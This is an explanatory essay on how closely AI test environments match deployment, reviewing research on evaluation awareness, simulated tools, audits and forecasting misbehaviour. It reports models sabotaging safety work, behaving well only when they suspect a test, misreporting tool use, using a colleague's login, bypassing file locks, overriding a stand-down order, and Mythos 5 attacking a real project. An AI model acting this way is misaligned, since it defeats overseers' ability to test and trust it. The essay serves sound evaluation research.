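Before omitting a feature, the evaluator must show that it never changes the best action. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) studies how hard this is for a fixed decision system. If the system is a compact program with yes-or-no inputs, checking whether one input is irrelevant is coNP-complete, even with only two actions. A counterexample is a pair of situations that differ only in that input and call for different actions. Verifying a counterexample is easy, but no known method can quickly show in every case that none exists. With 100 inputs, there are about 6 × 10²⁹ pairs to compare.

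Past records can make an input look irrelevant. Simas describes a controller with two hazard sensors. It should brake if both are off, steer if only the second is on, and continue if the first is on. If the records contain only cases where both sensors are off or both are on, either sensor seems enough by itself, but both are necessary in the full set of situations.

The same was true of a classifier that reads handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce its answers on 510 images it had not been trained on, but fifteen were necessary for all 4.3 billion possible images. Simas could establish the result for every possible image because the classifier was a decision tree, whose branches divide the images into a manageable number of groups. Evaluators can look for similar structure in their own environments, or build the deployed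 system so that it never reads the feature, in which case inspecting the code is enough.

### The locked drawer

Suppose an agent's task is to file invoices. The real office has a locked drawer full of cash, with the key on a hook nearby. The evaluator leaves the drawer out of the simulated office because it has no bearing on the invoices. In the real office, one agent files the invoices and stops, while another files them equally well and then takes the cash. Both have perfect records in the test because the simulated office has no cash to take.

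This is the main safety objection to tests built around a known goal. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up to the work of Grimm and colleagues, describes such models' ability to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage. That is reasonable for planning, but not for a test meant to detect theft.

Knowing that the agent performs its task optimally doesn't help. The thief also performs optimally, because it opens the drawer only after filing the last invoice and so loses no reward. The stricter rules for merging states don't help either. Even the first rule in the table compares only rewards and moves between groups of states, so it can merge an office with a full drawer and one with an empty drawer. Bisimulation that also compares everything the agent sees would keep the two offices separate, as long as the agent can look inside the drawer.

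The evaluator can put the drawer back and add theft to the things the test must preserve. But a real office also has personal letters, colleagues' passwords and a company credit card, and the evaluator will restore only the temptations they think of. Restoring all of them would eliminate most of the saving.

### A single agent

The narrowest class contains one agent. An evaluator who knew its whole policy could calculate what it would do and would not need to test it. In practice, evaluators have seen the agent act in one environment and want to predict what it will do in another.

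Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far this is possible under generous assumptions. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to work best, according to its own internal model of cause and effect. They also assume that this model gives the right probabilities for the outcomes of each decision in the environment where the evaluator observed the agent, and that the evaluator knows what the agent is trying to achieve.

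In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure, which is at one of two levels, also affects the result. The AI is then to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models fit everything the evaluator has seen, but they favour opposite treatments:

| Success rate | Treatment A | Treatment B |
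|---|---|---|
| Observed in ordinary patients | 40% | 60% |
| Expected with the second drug, first internal model | 20% | 80% |
| Expected with the second drug, second internal model | 80% | 40% |

The ambiguity arises because only 40 percent of the ordinary patients had the blood pressure that the drug produces. The records do not reveal how the AI expects the other 60 percent to respond once the drug has changed their blood pressure. In the simplest case, where the agent has no other information about the patient, the evaluator can rule out A exactly when

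P(B succeeds, level z) > P(A succeeds, level z) + 1 − P(level z).

Here z is the level that the drug produces, and the probabilities come from ordinary patients. The left side is the lowest success rate the AI could expect from B, and the right side is the highest it could expect from A. The condition fails in the example, because 0.4 is less than 0.2 + 0.6. It would hold if 90 percent of ordinary patients already had that blood pressure, and B worked for all of them and A for half, because 0.9 is greater than 0.45 + 0.1. The evaluator would then know that the AI will not choose A.

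A test is therefore most informative about an agent in deployment when deployment consists largely of situations that were common in the test. Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range of predictions further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns that part of the environment has changed in an unspecified way, its past behaviour cannot rule out any decision. This may apply to an agent that believes it has left the test, if the evaluator does not know what else the agent believes has changed.

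### Learning the limits from tests

Evaluators often learn an agent's limits by testing it, so the argument for a cheaper test is partly circular. Suppose an evaluator omits the drawer because the agent never stole anything in earlier tests. If the agent behaved well because it recognised those tests, it might still steal in other settings, and a test without the drawer cannot reveal this. Similarly, an agent that fails to predict a weak random number generator may be unable to do so, or it may have had a poor prompt or failed on purpose.

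Using some evidence from elsewhere would avoid this circularity. For example, developers know what they trained the agent to do. If they trained it by trial and error in a particular environment, they can reasonably suppose that it knows what its actions lead to there. But it may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward. In the medical example, the evaluator can normally be sure that the AI expects B's success rate to be at most 40 percentage points below A's. If the AI is really pursuing a substitute goal, and the evaluator knows only that this goal is met in at least 90 percent of successful cases, Bellot and colleagues calculate that the guarantee weakens to 64 points. If the evaluator knows nothing about how the two goals are related, there is no guarantee.

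An agent's architecture gives firmer limits. A developer can count how many bits the agent can store and how many operations it can perform in a session, without relying on its behaviour. These figures rule out trying 10⁷⁷ keys, but not using a mathematical shortcut. They no longer hold if the agent can store notes or run programs on another machine, and they can't be used to infer its goals.

Inspecting an agent's internal workings could provide evidence about its goals. Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of the causal structure behind an agent's decisions can narrow the range of possible behaviour. But current methods can miss things. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment, a model kept acting on a cue after a probe's accuracy had fallen to about chance. Researchers also have to check their inspection tools on models whose goals they already know, and if they learned those goals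 from tests, the reasoning is circular again.

A developer can impose a limit on an agent instead of discovering one. If the agent has no clock and loses its memory after every session, both in deployment and in the test, the evaluator doesn't have to reproduce delays or earlier sessions. These restrictions make the agent less useful, and the developer has to make sure that it can't get around them. Developers have no equally direct way to impose a goal, so an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent steals still has to include an opportunity to steal in the test.

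## How closely do current test environments match deployment for particular AI models?

Evaluators cannot check a test environment for a real AI agent as they could a small model of a card deck, because nobody can write down the complete interface of a live service. They have to measure how closely the test matches deployment instead. Some ask models to tell test records from real ones. Others forecast how often a model will misbehave and compare the forecast with what happens after release, or change part of the test environment and see whether the results change. The findings differ a good deal from model to model.

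### Telling simulated sessions from real ones

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. In April 2026, Souly and colleagues measured it using records of AISI staff working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each real session, and several Claude models then attempted the same tasks in a simulation, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and wrote the tools' outputs. To make the simulation convincing, the researchers inspected the messages Claude Code sends to Anthropic and imitated its tools and the way it manages long sessions.

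Given one simulated and one real session in random order, most of the models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated one. The best, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 percent of the time, which proves a total variation distance of at least 0.12 if that is its true accuracy. (An accuracy reliably below 50 percent would prove a difference too, because the evaluator could reverse the answers.)

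The 62 percent is hard to interpret, however, because all the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model compared them with simulated sessions of its own. Opus 4.5 may therefore have reacted to the difference between agents, the difference between environments, or both. The study also covered GPT-5 but left it out of this comparison, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would have noticed the simulation.

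Newer models are better at telling simulated sessions from real ones. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, re-created 50 other Claude Code sessions from the user's first message. They report a *realism win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a model judges the simulated session to be more realistic than the real one. A rate of 50 percent would mean that the model chooses each equally often. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 compared each re-creation with the real session for the same task, the win rate was below 20 percent for both models, even with the best single method for making the simulation realistic.

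In a looser comparison, they matched each basic re-creation against all 50 real sessions. The realism win rate was 46.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31.3 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 21.8 percent for Opus 4.7 and 14.1 percent for Opus 4.8. Each model judged sessions in which it had been the agent, so the sessions also differed between models, and the simulation was not the one Souly and colleagues built. Still, a result near chance for one model is a poor guide to whether later models will detect a simulation.

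### Starting from real material

Continuing a real session convincingly seems easier than inventing one. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records came from ordinary use or from a test. It answered "test" for 5.4 percent of real ChatGPT conversations and for at least 98.9 percent of records from every group of standard tests, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. When the researchers kept real conversations and had the model rewrite only the next reply, the rate of "test" answers was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

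Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut 100 public coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue each one for up to three exchanges by playing the user and the tools. A judge preferred the continued sessions to other real sessions 42 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for the uncut originals and 29 percent for sessions simulated from scratch.

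The comparison between the continued and original sessions offers limited reassurance because it involved only ten of the sessions and the judge read each record from the beginning, including the real part. Differences between sessions accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores, as one would expect if the judge was mostly rating the real part. The agent being tested acts only in the simulated part, and a flaw there might be more noticeable to the agent than to a judge reading the whole record. Few agents mentioned a flaw, though. In five of 900 audits, a model raised the possibility of a test without concluding that it was in one. In one of these audits, Kimi K3 remarked that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value".

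Tools are the hardest part to simulate. Williams and colleagues tested their simulated tools on a discriminator, GPT-5.4, which was given the shared beginning of a session and two possible endings. With a bare simulator, the discriminator mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. With the full set of aids, such as the original session, this rose to 49.5 percent. The researchers had used other agents to improve both the simulator's and the discriminator's instructions over eight rounds, so they had not deliberately left the discriminator weak.

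The first figure means that the discriminator was right 88.4 percent of the time, which proves a distance of at least 0.38 between the endings. The second proves almost nothing, since one discriminator's failure doesn't put an upper limit on the distance. GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated tool replies, so it may have overlooked the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself. GPT-5.5, the model the researchers wanted to assess, might have noticed them.

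### When the task itself looks like a test

Souly and colleagues' simulation was far less convincing when they used it to look for sabotage. In these scenarios, a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and gets an opportunity to undermine a safety project, such as one that aims to make another model less inclined to resist being replaced. The Claude models could usually tell these sessions from real ones, and their stated reason was often that the work was more sensitive than anything in the real sessions.

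Souly and colleagues call this *task-driven awareness* because the request itself raises the suspicion. *Environment-driven awareness* comes from flaws in the simulation, such as a tool reply that looks made up. Better simulation can reduce environment-driven awareness but doesn't make the request less suspicious.

They argue that task-driven awareness need not invalidate a test, because the same requests would make the model equally suspicious in deployment if they were equally common there. The identical-interface result supports this, and the test may not need the same mix of tasks as deployment. Suppose a model sabotages 2 percent of sessions on safety research and no others. If one deployment session in 1,000 involves safety research, the model will sabotage one session in 50,000, as long as the safety sessions in the test match those in deployment.

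That last condition is demanding. A model might sabotage a project only when it is at least 95 percent sure that the project is real. The opening request leaves it unsure in both the test and deployment. In deployment, it then reads months of correspondence and gets hundreds of consistent replies from its tools, until it has little doubt left. A 30-turn simulation may end before the model becomes that sure, in which case the evaluator will see no sabotage. The argument therefore requires the test to match whole sessions, not just the opening request.

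Souly and colleagues also thought that models were probably not yet doing many of these high-stakes tasks in deployment, which left little to compare the scenarios with. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. But Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 percent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 percent with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 and 36.3 percent. The result is good evidence that these models don't sabotage such projects indiscriminately, but weak evidence about a model that waits until it judges that it is unlikely to be caught. In later tests, AISI found no spontaneous sabotage by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 either, but could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they recognised the test.

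### Forecasting misbehaviour before release

A more direct check is to predict how often a new model will misbehave, then compare the prediction with the actual rate. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4, and retrospectively for earlier models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. As in the coding test, the new model continued conversations that people had begun with its predecessor, but here it wrote only the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before they looked at its actual rates.

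Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the actual rates. This is because the most common kind of misbehaviour was over 100 times as frequent as the rarest, and such differences largely persist from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

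The researchers had predicted in advance that their simulation would beat this simple assumption, but it did not. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the nine where the rate was more stable. This would favor using the simulation for categories whose rates are about to change, but evaluators don't know which categories those will be.

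The simulation is more useful for predicting the direction of a change. For changes by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual tests use prompts chosen because earlier models responded badly to them. Where the two methods could be compared, the simulation got 12 of 13 such changes right, compared with seven for the usual tests.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer estimate.

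To find out where such errors came from, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations that people had really had with GPT-5.4:

- If the simulated rate still differed from the real one, the conversations could not be to blame, so the difference measured the error in the environment.
- If GPT-5.4 behaved differently in simulations that started from GPT-5.2's conversations, the environment was the same in both cases, so the difference measured the error from using an outdated sample of conversations.

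Most of the largest errors came from the environment, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service, which they have since fixed. The two errors can also partly cancel, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

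The rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more between weeks of a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Users' habits change, and so do the instructions that OpenAI gives the model, so even a perfect copy of the service in one month could give a poor forecast for the next.

All these figures are for OpenAI's reasoning models in ordinary chat, and they exclude business customers, the coding agent and any conversation with an attached file. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a sample of one million. Outsiders can use the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, but the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Nobody has yet checked whether WildChat works as well for models from other companies.

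### More realism, opposite results

Ahlqvist and colleagues found evidence against correcting for an unrealistic test by assuming that every model behaves somewhat worse in reality. They studied *audits*, in which one language model, the *auditor*, receives a short description of a scenario and plays the user and the tools to see whether another model misbehaves. In their method, the auditor drafts each action four times. A copy of the model being tested criticises the drafts, the auditor revises each of them twice, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use.

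| Model tested | Realism win rate, standard audit | Realism win rate, refined audit | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The refined audits cost about as much as letting the auditor run for 235 turns instead of 30. In the longer audits, the auditor could start over and try several approaches. Some of these attempts drew out more misbehaviour but were less realistic. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic attempt had a win rate of 18 percent, compared with 28 percent for refined audits of the same scenarios.

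For coding tasks, the researchers also ran each model inside the real harness its developer supplies, which raised the win rate from 9 to 21 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1 to 3 percent for GPT-5.5. The gains for three other models were not statistically significant. Combining both methods gave the highest win rate for every model, but GPT-5.5 still picked the simulated session only 9 percent of the time.

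Refined audits tend to follow the scenario less closely, because an auditor can make a session more realistic by leaving out the test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for following the scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the other models. GPT-5.5's score fell because its critiques of the drafts mentioned the scenario's purpose only about 9 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for Opus 4.8's critiques. When Opus 4.8 was the critic instead, the audits of GPT-5.5 followed the scenario again. The gains in realism remained when the analysis included only scenarios that the auditor had followed.

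GPT-5.5's score for concerning behaviour fell by almost as much in audits that stayed close to the scenario, so drift does not explain the improvement. Refinement had much the same effect on every model's audits, making them longer, more gradual and less blunt, but the models had different weaknesses.

In one scenario, the model monitors emissions at a power station. In the standard audit, GPT-5.5 found falsified readings, was ordered to stand down, and alerted the regulator anyway. In the refined version, there was no such order and emissions had not exceeded any limit, so GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the proper channel and left the rest to the managers. In another scenario, the model is a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market. Sonnet 4.6 refused to help when the instructions made this explicit. When they read like those of an ordinary online shop, it produced a ranked list of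 sellers before noticing its mistake.

These examples also show that refinement changed more than the realism of the audits. It removed some temptations and provocations and added others, so we can't tell from the results how much of the change came from models being less suspicious. But no single correction for unrealistic audits would have worked for all four models, because one based on the other three would have adjusted GPT-5.5's score in the wrong direction.

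Models also differ when the realism is about the same. Lim and Neo put three models through the same situations, and each misbehaved most in a different one. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's login details after its own had failed. GPT-5.6 Terra was the most likely to get around a lock on a file, and Kimi K3 was the most likely to change code when the user had only asked a question about it. After the researchers added an explicit rule against unlocking files, Kimi K3 still sometimes did it, while the other two models stopped entirely. A developer who had tested only those two might have concluded that a written rule was enough.

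### Changing the simulator

Another way to test a simulated environment is to replace the simulator and see whether the results stay the same. *OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate workplaces that have no public test environment, such as hospitals, warehouses and customs offices. Eight agents attempted the same 382 tasks with each of three simulators. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed, to the nearest percent, with its rank in brackets.

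| Agent | Simulator: Gemini 3 Flash | Simulator: Qwen 3.5 Plus | Simulator: GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80% (1) | 74% (1) | 42% (1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% (2) | 69% (2) | 28% (4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% (3) | 66% (3) | 34% (2) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 70% (4) | 62% (6) | 28% (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70% (5) | 65% (4) | 30% (3) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% (6) | 52% (8) | 23% (8) |
| GLM-5 | 63% (7) | 64% (5) | 24% (7) |
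| MiniMax M2.7 | 54% (8) | 55% (7) | 25% (6) |

GPT-5.2 was the best agent with every simulator, but when it served as the simulator, the average score fell to 29.3 percent. In one task, an agent had to discharge an emergency patient and move another patient into the vacated room. GPT-5.2 made up two empty rooms, the agent reasonably used one of them, and the task counted as a failure. In another task, GPT-5.2 left the only suitable specialist off a staff list. In a third, it refused a product return because of a deadline that was not in the task.

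The Gemini and Qwen simulators ranked 24 of the 28 possible pairs of agents in the same order. Hu and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable simulator gives reliable rankings. But even these two simulators' scores for Kimi K2.5 differed by 12 points, and neither ranking has been compared with performance in a real hospital or warehouse. Two simulators could produce similar rankings because they contain the same errors about how hospitals work.

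The comparison also favours Gemini 3 Flash, because Hu and colleagues used it to create the tasks and removed those that no agent could solve with it. They did not do this for the other simulators, so some of the failures with GPT-5.2 may come from tasks that had become impossible. Either way, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 72 percent depends on the simulator as well as the agent, so an evaluator has to check the simulator against the real workplace to find out what the agent would do in deployment.

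### Awareness that models do not mention

Many developers measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. A low count can mean that the model noticed nothing, or that it noticed and didn't say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's tests of two Claude models. When testers asked after a session, Opus 4.6 recognised a test 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent. Counting only unprompted remarks would have made the newer model look less aware.

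Researchers would like to detect such silent awareness from a model's internal activity, but they usually can't check whether a detector is right. To make this possible, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believes it is in a test, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. A detector's output can then be compared with whether the sign appears. The sign appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to a standard multiple-choice exam, but in only 0.1 percent when the model was told that it was not being evaluated, so it seems to depend on what the model believes about its situation.

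The researchers then tried three types of detector, none of which had access to the sign's meaning. They scored each by how often it ranked an answer with the sign above one without it, where 0.5 is chance. The best versions had median scores of 0.63, 0.66 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, but on one set none of them did reliably better than chance. Their true performance may be lower, because the researchers picked these versions after seeing the scores.

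It is uncertain how far this applies to other models. The trained model reacted mainly to exam-like questions. It put the sign on only 5 percent of its answers to a set of harmful requests, but on 94 percent when told it was being evaluated. Detectors might do better on a model without this unusual training, or worse on a more capable model that had learned by itself not to mention that it recognized a test. For now, neither reasoning that doesn't mention a test nor a detector that finds no test awareness is good evidence that a model mistook a test for deployment.

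### Models that know and act anyway

Recognising a test affects the result only if the model acts on it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for the July incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. When a long session exceeds what a model can hold in memory, software replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools, so no one could be harmed.

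When asked separately with about four of the edits in place, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 attempts.

Anthropic's replays of a different incident had supported the same conclusion, since making the internet look more real did not change how often Mythos 5 attacked. Anthropic also found that, in its own incidents, Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". For instance, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained instructions for AI coding assistants and often inferred that the maintainer was also an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

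In this kind of task, a test that Mythos 5 believes is a simulation may still be a fair guide to its behaviour in deployment. Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also often attacked in situations where they said that an attack would cause real harm. Opus 5.5 never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test. Models that think so generally hold back, so its good behaviour could be partly a response to the test. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust the results.

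Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says that the environment is simulated, because some models say the same in deployment. A model that attacks a target it calls imaginary may do so again when the target is real, as Mythos 5 did in July. If a model holds back because it suspects a test, however, its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do without that suspicion.
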